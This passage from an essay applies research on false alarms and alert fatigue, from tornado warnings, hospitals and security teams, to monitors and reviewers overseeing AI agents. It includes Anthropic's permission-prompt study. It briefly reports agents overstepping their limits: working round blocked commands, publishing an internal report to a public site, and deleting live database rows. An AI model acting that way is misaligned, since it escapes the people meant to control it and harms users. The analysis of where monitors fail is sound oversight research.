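These field studies all compare people whose circumstances differed in other ways too. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, avoided this problem by setting the false alarm rate themselves. Their participants, who were mostly students, played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000.

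A computer advised some groups to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, and the threshold differed between groups. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights, which gives these results for each version of the advice:

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | False alarm ratio | Cost of always following the advice |
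|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

The best advice was wrong 64% of the time. Salting costs a fifth as much as the penalty for not salting before a freeze, so it saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, even though most of those nights don't freeze.

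Participants followed the advice most in the two middle groups, where it was false 64% and 60% of the time. Neither compliance nor the quality of decisions differed significantly between those two groups. Participants followed the advice less when it was false 68% of the time, which is a cry-wolf effect. They also followed it less at 53%, probably because the computer was then missing 11 of the 18 freezes. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling the result the first evidence they knew of for a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions "using a controlled experimental approach", though they considered the effect moderate in size.

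Even if the effect was small, it could cancel the benefit of the advice. Participants who received the 68% version without a stated probability made no better decisions on average than a control group that received no advice. Yet following that version every night would have cost only $1,000 more than following the best one.

Participants' stated trust did not match their behaviour. Trust was lowest in the group with the most false alarms and highest in the group with the fewest, but the group with the fewest followed the advice no more than chance agreement would predict. If an AI company surveys its reviewers, they could easily report high trust in a monitor that misses most of what it should catch.

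The experiment has two limits that matter here. All four false alarm ratios lay between 53% and 68%, so it can't reveal what happens at 10% or 95%. And because changing the threshold also changed the number of alerts and the number of misses, the experiment does not isolate the effect of false alarms from either. (Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions, which bears on how an alert should show its confidence.)

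### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because some researchers used the official false alarm ratio and others used people's impression of it, while calling both by the same name. The two are only weakly related. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of the areas. The official ratio predicted whether people acted, but their impression of it did not.

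It's hard to see how a ratio that people don't notice could discourage them. Trainor and colleagues suggest that experience might shape people's habits without their consciously estimating the ratio. Or the official ratio might be correlated with something else about those counties or storms. With only 17 events, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

People's impressions of false alarms are hard to interpret because they may result from distrust rather than cause it. People in that survey who trusted their local forecasters rated false alarms as less frequent, regardless of their county's record. Low trust probably leads people to perceive more errors, which would explain part of the link Ripberger and colleagues find between the two. Studies of impressions also disagree. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, in which those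 who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, but they found the opposite in their own study.

Casualties and survey answers also measure different parts of the process. A survey answer describes what one person did after hearing a warning, while a death can result from a failure at any stage, such as a tired official deciding not to sound a siren or a broadcaster playing down a warning. False alarms could therefore raise the death toll without making householders less willing to shelter. Surveys also leave out the people who died, and survivors may exaggerate how prudent they were.

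Regional differences make the casualty figures harder to interpret. Most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because many people there live in mobile homes, and the counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had false alarm ratios well above the national average. High ratios and high death tolls would therefore occur together to some extent even if nobody stopped heeding warnings. A regression can adjust only for known, measurable differences. To rule out the rest, researchers would need to follow the same places as their false alarm ratios changed.

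Even when people fail to act, complacency may not be the reason. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the most common explanation, given by 33%, was that the storm did not seem to be a threat. Another 21% said previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, and only 11% did not believe the alert was accurate. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* also questions the habit of blaming complacency whenever people don't shelter.

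### Near misses

The official false-alarm ratio also includes many warnings that the public does not consider false. In their 2007 paper on weather warnings, Barnes and colleagues proposed treating accuracy as a continuum, with close calls between hits and false alarms. South Carolina's evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, for example, turned out to be unnecessary, but people could see that the threat had been real because both hurricanes came ashore in the next state.

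Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of forecasters lying. About 7% thought of a test or a malfunction, such as a siren set off by accident, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

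These distinctions help to explain how people can believe that the false alarm ratio is 39% when it is 87%. The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)* quotes researchers who say that less than 1% of a warned area experiences a tornado. If 30% of warnings are correct, a tornado will strike a given home in the warned area after fewer than 3 in every 1,000 warnings. People who counted a warning as false whenever a tornado missed their home would put the ratio above 99%. Evidently, people accept weaker confirmation, such as hail, a black sky or damage in the next town.

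People also receive warnings meant for other places. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* surveyed Oklahomans after two storm systems in 2016 and found that this was surprisingly common, while few people inside a warned area missed the warning. The official false alarm ratio doesn't count these misdirected warnings, although they may cause confusion and complacency. Similarly, when an AI company's monitor sends an alert to the wrong team, its precision figure doesn't change, but those reviewers receive an alert that is useless to them.

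False alarms caused by malfunctions seem to do more harm than near misses, in which a real storm explains the warning, but the evidence is anecdotal. Nautilus describes Carnation, a town where an emergency siren has gone off falsely many times. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic but wait and try to find out whether it was real.

Monitors produce both kinds of error. If an agent meets a blocked command, looks for a way round it, and gives up, an alert about this is a near miss, and a reviewer who reads the transcript can see why the monitor raised it. If the monitor flags a test file full of fake passwords as a real leak, the alert is closer to the siren on a clear day, particularly if the same file triggers it every morning. A company that records both as "false" can't tell whether its monitor is cautious or broken. It should also decide how to tell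 reviewers the outcome, because a near miss can protect the monitor's credibility only if reviewers find out how close it came to a real incident.

### Measuring movement instead of memory

Location data could settle some of the disagreement because they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. *Mobility as a Hazard Signal*, from the traffic-data company INRIX, describes a recent University of Alabama project that compared travel patterns and road speeds in Tuscaloosa during tornado watches and warnings with those in normal conditions. The researchers plan to extend the work to Birmingham.

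The project was not designed to test the cry-wolf effect. To do that, researchers would have to compare how much a town's traffic changes when a warning follows a run of false alarms and when it follows a run of correct warnings. Comparing within one town would also remove most of the regional confounding. Traffic data would still not show much of the response, such as people moving from the bedroom to the basement. AI companies are better placed to run this comparison on their own staff, because their logs can record when a reviewer opened each alert, what the reviewer looked at and what the reviewer did next.

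### What false alarm ratio a designer can tolerate

A modest cry-wolf effect probably exists, but these studies show no false alarm level at which people suddenly stop responding. Many people still take shelter in places where most warnings are false, and the one controlled experiment found no significant difference between advice that was wrong 64% of the time and 60% of the time. A false alarm ratio of 83% therefore does not by itself make a monitor useless.

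The 2012 change in tornado warnings is a useful test of whether to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Detection fell from 75% to 58%, so people would have had to respond to warnings about 29% more often to take protective action in the same share of tornadoes. If 50% of people acted on warnings before the change, 65% would have had to do so afterward. Trainor and colleagues' estimate, the most pessimistic of the survey results, implies that a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise the response rate from 50% to only about 51% for any protective action and 54% for sheltering. Even if the cry-wolf effect is as large as they found, the higher warning threshold lost many more responses than it gained.

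This calculation leaves out the time people save when they don't shelter unnecessarily, and the fact that most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak. It also attributes the whole benefit to the lower ratio, although the number of false alarms fell much further. Simmons and Sutter drew a less one-sided conclusion from casualty data. They found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Neither result supports raising a threshold only to protect a warning system's reputation.

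Better discrimination can reduce false alarms without losing hits. Designers who have reduced false alarms need to check whether they have also lost hits. If thezvi is right that Anthropic's second-stage filter discarded most of the true positives in two tests along with the false ones, the filter resembles the forecasters' 2012 change in that respect.

The weather studies are a much weaker guide to how many alerts reviewers can handle. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged between 12 and 13 tornado warnings in five years. Anthropic's researchers read about four times that many transcripts, 50, in a week. A household that shelters unnecessarily twice a year loses perhaps an hour, but reviewers with the same false alarm ratio could lose most of their working week, and they may respond worse simply because they are tired or behind. The salting game, with 60 decisions in one sitting,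 is closer to a reviewer's pace, and in that game a few more false alarms cancelled out the value of the advice.

These findings don't establish a universal cut-off for the false alarm ratio, mainly because the effort of checking an alert and the harm from ignoring a true one vary so much. If checking an alert takes ten minutes and catching a true one saves an hour of repair work, checking breaks even when one alert in six is true, which is a false alarm ratio of 83%. If catching a true one prevents a leak that would take 40 hours to clean up, checking breaks even at one in 240, or 99.6%. A monitor's alerts could therefore be barely worth checking for one kind of incident and well worth checking for another, even with the same error rates.

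Those break-even figures assume that reviewers check every alert. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) drops the equivalent assumption from the standard calculation for weather forecasts and lets compliance fall as false alarms increase. The best threshold then depends on users' intolerance of false alarms as well as on the costs and losses. Forecasters have only rough and conflicting estimates of the public's intolerance, and a figure for households would be a poor guess for a security team. A designer would do better to measure how the team's response changes after a run of false alarms, and to set the tolerable ratio of false alarms separately for each kind of alert.

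## How professionals respond to frequent alerts

A household gets a few tornado warnings a year about its own safety, while a reviewer may get dozens of alerts in a day about a system that belongs to someone else. The reviewer is also paid to respond and can read the transcript to see what the agent did. Some of these differences might make reviewers more likely to respond than households, and others less likely. The evidence on the two groups comes from separate studies, so we can only infer how far the weather findings apply to reviewers.

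Professionals probably respond less when alerts are frequent, because frequent alerts take more time and each one is less remarkable. Lim and colleagues' respondents greatly underestimated how often tornado warnings were false, which may be part of why the public keeps responding to them. Reviewers who close 50 alerts a week will have a much better idea of how many are false, so they won't keep responding for that reason. In an experiment described below, participants who had watched an alarm system make 100 judgments could usually estimate its hits and false alarms quite accurately.

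Lower personal stakes should also weaken the response, though less so for a user at a held prompt, whose own project may be at risk. Pay strengthens it, but only for work the employer measures. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of the analysts who watch company networks for attacks, notes that some employers judge analysts by how many tickets they close. Pay then ensures that somebody answers each alert, even if they don't read it.

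Access to the evidence is the difference most likely to raise the response, and laboratory experiments have tested it directly.

### Answering only some of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

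Matching is a poor policy. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are true and a student, unable to tell which, answers a quarter of all alarms at random. The student catches only a quarter of the real emergencies and makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every emergency. Which of these is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a wasted response, but matching never beats both. In the earlier example, where 8 of the 48 alerts were hits, a reviewer who matched would act on 8 alerts and catch one or two of the 8 harmful actions.

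Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that an average can make people seem to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, even when many of them don't. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of passing containers, and they couldn't verify its results. By the second half, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them on average. But among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

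A company that tracks only its team's average response rate would miss differences between reviewers. If half the reviewers investigate every alert and the other half investigate none, the average is the same as if everyone investigated half of their alerts, but the problem is with particular people.

Ignoring the alarms was also the right choice in that experiment when fewer than half were true, because participants lost as many points for a miss as for a needless response. That threshold doesn't apply to a reviewer when a leak is far worse than an unnecessary check.

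### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students look up a container's true state before deciding. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't work on their other task. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and no student ignored more than 90% of them. The researchers had expected people to ignore alarms that were nearly always false.

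They also made the right decision on 98% of those alarms. Students whose alarms were true 70% of the time made the right decision on only 82%, because they more often acted on an alarm without checking it. Raising precision alone may therefore not improve reviewers' decisions, since reviewers may check more precise alerts less carefully.

All the checking reduced the students' other work. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students filled about 61 supply orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment raised the time per check to about 14 seconds, but the pattern barely changed, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth, the amount of other work did affect how people handled the alarms. People seem to tolerate a slow check better than having too many things to do at once.

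These results are a good reason to give reviewers easy access to the evidence, but the experimental task was easier than real review. The check always gave a definite answer within seconds, and the alarm blocks lasted about 13 minutes each. Reading an agent's transcript can take much longer and still leave the agent's intent unclear, and a reviewer has to keep doing it for months.

### False alarms that slow people down

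People can accept nearly every true alert and still respond badly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had a voice alert to help them spot gauge failures. For one group, the alert sounded at all 40 failures and 32 times when nothing was wrong, a precision of 56%. For another, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

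Students who received false alarms accepted 93% of the true alerts, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to one, apparently because they double-checked the gauge first. Students whose alert was never false took 0.37 seconds. The students who received false alarms also accepted 35% of them, and overall they detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students who had no alert.

False alarms also reduced reliance. While the alert was silent, students in the false-alarm group followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alert, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge even though their alert never missed a failure. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. The researchers suggest that false alarms make people see the whole system as error-prone because they are obvious at once, while misses may go unnoticed.

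Each group had only eight students, so the exact figures mean little. Manzey and colleagues also found no such effect on reliance in their first experiment, though lower reliance would have been harder to see there because participants had no gauge to glance at. Still, the delay matters when measuring an action rate. The false-alarm group would have scored 93% in a log that recorded only whether a reviewer eventually accepted a true alert, but response times would have shown that something was wrong.

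### Rare targets

Even without false alarms, reviewers can miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. When tools were rarer, people stopped searching sooner and missed more of them: 7% when half the images contained a tool, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

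Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, which suggests that they had been pressing "no target" out of habit and noticing too late. Wolfe's group later found that with more realistic baggage images, many misses remained even when people could correct themselves. Users clicking through approval prompts fall into a similar habit, so giving them a few seconds to cancel an approval might catch some errors, though this is inferred from image searches and has not been tested.

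The rarity of harmful actions is another reason for a company to filter what reviewers read. In the example of 10,000 actions, harmful ones make up 0.1% of the raw stream, far below the lowest rate that Wolfe and colleagues tested, but 17% of the alerts. If reading transcripts resembles searching images, reviewers should miss a smaller share of the harmful actions among the alerts than they would in the raw stream.

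The benefit depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Even if one alert in six shows a careless deletion, the queue may contain almost no scheming. A researcher who reads it mainly to find scheming is then looking for something very rare, whatever the monitor's precision.

### Habituation, workload and distrust

Hospitals have the longest experience with professionals who stop responding to alerts, a problem they call alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety agency, describes how busy workers become desensitised to alerts because there are so many and most don't matter. Workload, the number of alerts and their lack of importance are three different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

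| Cause | Why the response weakens | Sign in the logs | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same signal keeps repeating, even if it is true | Responses fall with each repeat and recover when the alert looks different | Fewer repeats, and a distinct look for serious alerts |
| Workload | The reviewer has too little time or attention | Responses fall at busy times and recover at quiet ones | More reviewers, fewer alerts or fewer competing tasks |
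| Distrust | The reviewer expects the alert to be false or useless | Responses follow the alert type's past record, even at quiet times | Better precision, and evidence the reviewer can check |

Reviewers can learn from their colleagues to distrust alerts, even without bad experiences of their own. PSNet describes a hospitalised teenager who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts". A new reviewer could pick up the same habit from their team in the first week.

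People who distrust alerts may not feel tired of them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, so there was no fatigue. If a company asked its reviewers only whether they felt fatigued, it could get a reassuring answer from people who had stopped relying on the monitor.

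### Repeated reminders in primary care

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate could hardly fall further.

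Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague would be about a third as likely to accept any given one (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

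Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is limited evidence that workload doesn't affect acceptance, because annual totals partly reflect who works full time and don't show whether a clinician was rushed when a reminder appeared. The number of reminders per visit is also arguably a measure of workload.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because later patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and habituation would also produce the lower acceptance of repeated reminders. The researchers also cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

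Alternatively, clinicians may have dismissed repeats because their reason for dismissing the original still held. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. The study couldn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones, so some of them may have been sound. Either way, repeating an alert that a reviewer has already considered seems to gain little unless something has changed.

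### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or one about every eight minutes. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. (The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is the false alarm ratio.)

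One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined. The software missed this patient's heartbeats because the heart's electrical signal was weak in some of the monitor's leads, although it was strong enough in another. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the problem wasn't limited to one patient. But fixing this fault would have removed almost half of the alarms in the sample without any change to the staff.

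Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate near the hospital's default limit, and nobody had adjusted the settings. An AI monitor could also produce too many alerts if one project routinely uses commands that look dangerous. Before a company concludes that its reviewers have become careless, it should check whether a few users, projects or rules account for most of the alerts.

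Many true alarms were also useless. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. Even a monitor with no false alarms would have sounded 14 times for each episode that needed treatment, so a nurse could reasonably learn to wait and see whether the alarm stopped.

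Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Evidence on how alarms affect staff is less exact. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff ignored alarms, and in some hospitals they switched them off. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have neither an agreed measure of alarm fatigue nor good evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Hospital research therefore provides no safe daily limit that a designer could adopt.

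### Security analysts and benign triggers

Security analysts do the job most like a reviewer's. They work through a queue of software-generated alerts about other people's computers, and they can investigate before they act. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 of them and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. The 99% in the paper's title is an estimate rather than a measurement, and comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent reported a similar false positive rate, with one real threat in 100 alerts, but another reported a much lower rate, with 50 of 200 alerts legitimate.

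The interviews also showed that many of these "false positives" were correct detections with an innocent explanation, which analysts called benign triggers. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java on hundreds of machines that the company has decided not to update. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

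Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, provide the measurements that the interviews lack. They analysed 115 million alerts that one operations centre received over four years, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 49% were benign triggers, and 27% were real attacks that had failed. Only 0.01% of the alerts, or roughly 11,500, were connected with successful attacks. There were 11 such attacks, so an analyst who missed one alert usually had other chances to notice the same attack.

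AI monitors produce benign triggers as well. Many of the alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring came from its own staff's deliberate tests, and an agent that deletes a thousand files may have been told to. Training the monitor to detect deletions better won't help in that case, because it already detects them. The monitor or the reviewer needs information about what the user authorised. The analysts described the same need. At one centre, they investigated a flood of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about, although the networking team sat right next to them.

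Distrust can cause harm even when a true alert reaches the right people. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. The company's new detection system found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had disabled that feature. The researchers say such caution is common, because security teams that see many false alarms don't want software to disrupt the business in response to one.

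### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The most direct evidence about people overseeing AI agents is the permission-prompt experiment described earlier, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Each of its 1,053 testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and the dangerous command did not run even if they approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode.

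| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Combining the two, so that either could stop a command, would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, a lower rate than on the rest, so those commands may have been hard for people and software for the same reasons.

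Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits all three causes of alert fatigue. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen the same box many times, has been working for a while, and has learned to expect harmless prompts. An experimenter would have to vary one cause at a time to separate them, for example by giving some testers a break or changing how the prompt looks. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, in which case the drop overstates how much individual testers declined.

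But fatigue within the session explains very little of the failure to refuse the command. If everyone had done as well as the testers who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. Those 36 extra refusals are 4% of the 910 misses, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would have prevented few of them. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have expected a prompt in a test environment to matter.

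### How far the result carries over

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had nothing of their own at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but they had no reason to think the prompts were the test.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it makes the classifier and published the result when announcing that automatic mode would become the default. An outside vendor ran the human part, though, and small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured a low false positive rate for an earlier version, which makes this objection less serious, but that version also missed 17% of real cases of overstepping, which are subtler than a planted command. Anthropic said then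 that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The 13.6% shows that few of the testers reviewed that carefully.

The study's biggest limitation for alert designers is that the testers weren't responding to alerts, since no monitor had picked out the dangerous command. They were also trying to finish something else, whereas reading is the main task for researchers working through a review queue. Those researchers should do better than 13.6%, although Anthropic's own reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags on training environments. The study does show that asking a person to approve everything has little value.

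Records of real use offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and another AI model graded the harm. The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

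Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Like the nurses who disabled their alarms, these users responded to too many requests by turning them off, including any that might have been important.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

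Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts work. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that many users click through by reflex, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who refused all the harmful commands and no others would approve 99.9% of commands. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because it was always right to refuse them.

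The gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention either, because a plan is more likely to deserve rejection. A user may reject one for using the wrong library or doing too much, without any thought of danger. But the gap does show that people who approve almost every command will still read and push back on something else from the same agent, which counts against the idea that they are simply too tired or too trusting to object.

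Several differences between plans and permission prompts could explain it. A plan arrives less often, comes at a natural pause in the work, and describes in ordinary language something the user has an opinion about. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command, which the user may not fully understand. Anthropic's figures can't show which difference matters most, but a designer can give alerts all these features of a plan by asking reviewers fewer, larger questions.

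But approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions. The agent that tried to publish an internal report turned to the public site only after its first upload failed. A plan written beforehand would probably have mentioned only the internal drive, and a careful user would have had no reason to reject it.

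## Setting the threshold and the number of alerts

Designers reduce the number of alerts by choosing a threshold, and reviewers never see the flags that fall below it. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

### From a million transcripts to fifty

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, of which 20 are seriously harmful. The monitor flags 18 of the 20 and 1% of the harmless ones. A second-stage filter keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, and reviewers have time to read 50 of the resulting alerts. (The 1%, 80% and 5% are close to what Anthropic has published about its own pipeline. The rest is invented.)

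| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Monitor's flags | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% |
| Alerts after the filter | 14.4 | 500 | 2.8% |
| 50 alerts read in no particular order | 1.4 | 48.6 | 2.8% |

Reviewers therefore read one or two of the 20 harmful transcripts. The monitor and the filter miss a total of 5.6, and another 13 are in the part of the queue that nobody reads.

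Catching more of the harmful transcripts would barely raise precision. If the monitor caught all 20, 16 of 516 alerts would be true, or 3.1%. Halving its false flags would raise precision to 5.4%.

Computer security faced the same problem earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which are affected by two intrusions. That is the same base rate as in the example. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At that false positive rate, software that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58%. But with 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

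Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He based this on research on power stations and factories, and noted that nobody had tested it for intrusion detection. His view was probably too pessimistic for people who can check an alarm quickly, since the students in the simulated chemical plant checked most alarms even when 90% were false. In the example, the 464 unread alerts are a more serious problem than the 2.8%.

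### Ranking the list

The simplest improvement is to sort the alerts so that reviewers first read the alerts most likely to be true cases. Let T(n) be the number of true cases among the first n alerts. In an unranked list, T(n) is 0.028n. For a ranked list, suppose T(n) = 16n / (n + 60), an invented curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

| Alerts read | True cases, unranked | True cases, ranked |
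|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 514 | 14 | 14 |

Reviewers still read 50 transcripts, but about seven of them are now harmful, with no change to the monitor or the staff. On this curve, the top alert has a 27% chance of being true, the 50th about 8%, and the last about 0.3%. If the harms differ greatly in size, sorting alerts by probability times loss makes more sense than sorting by probability alone.

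Ranking works only if the scores differ. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. They point out that if some share of harmless transcripts gets the top score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that share of them. In one of their tests, a monitor they built gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to their limit of 10%. In the example, a tie among just 0.1% of harmless transcripts would put 1,000 of them at the top of the list, and the 50 that go to reviewers would be a random draw from those. A designer should check how many items share the highest score before relying on the order. Averaging scores from several runs of the monitor, or having it compare the tied items with each other, might break the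 ties.

Pramod and colleagues also argue that review capacity determines the threshold in practice, rather than a target for precision. Because misuse is rare, nearly all flagged traffic is harmless, so a company can use the scores of ordinary transcripts alone to find the threshold that produces as many alerts as its reviewers can read. The 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues use is far too loose for a queue like this one, where it would allow 100,000 false flags a week.

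When a monitor holds an agent's action until a reviewer approves it, it can't rank that action against ones the agent hasn't taken yet, so the designer has to use a fixed threshold. Past scores show roughly how many approval prompts a given threshold will produce. Ranking alerts in a queue can also delay urgent ones, because if the system sorts the queue once a week, even the most urgent alert has to wait until then. A sensible compromise is to send any alert above a very high score immediately and rank the rest.

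### A better monitor or a higher threshold

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before an alert or by collecting better evidence. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two methods. Harold Brooks applied it to tornado warnings in 2004, and Brooks and Correia later updated the analysis. They score storms on a single scale, according to the weight of evidence that each will produce a tornado. The scores form two bell curves, one for tornadic storms and one for other storms. Tornadic storms tend to score higher, but the curves overlap, so any threshold produces both misses and false alarms. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a larger d′, which comes from better evidence.

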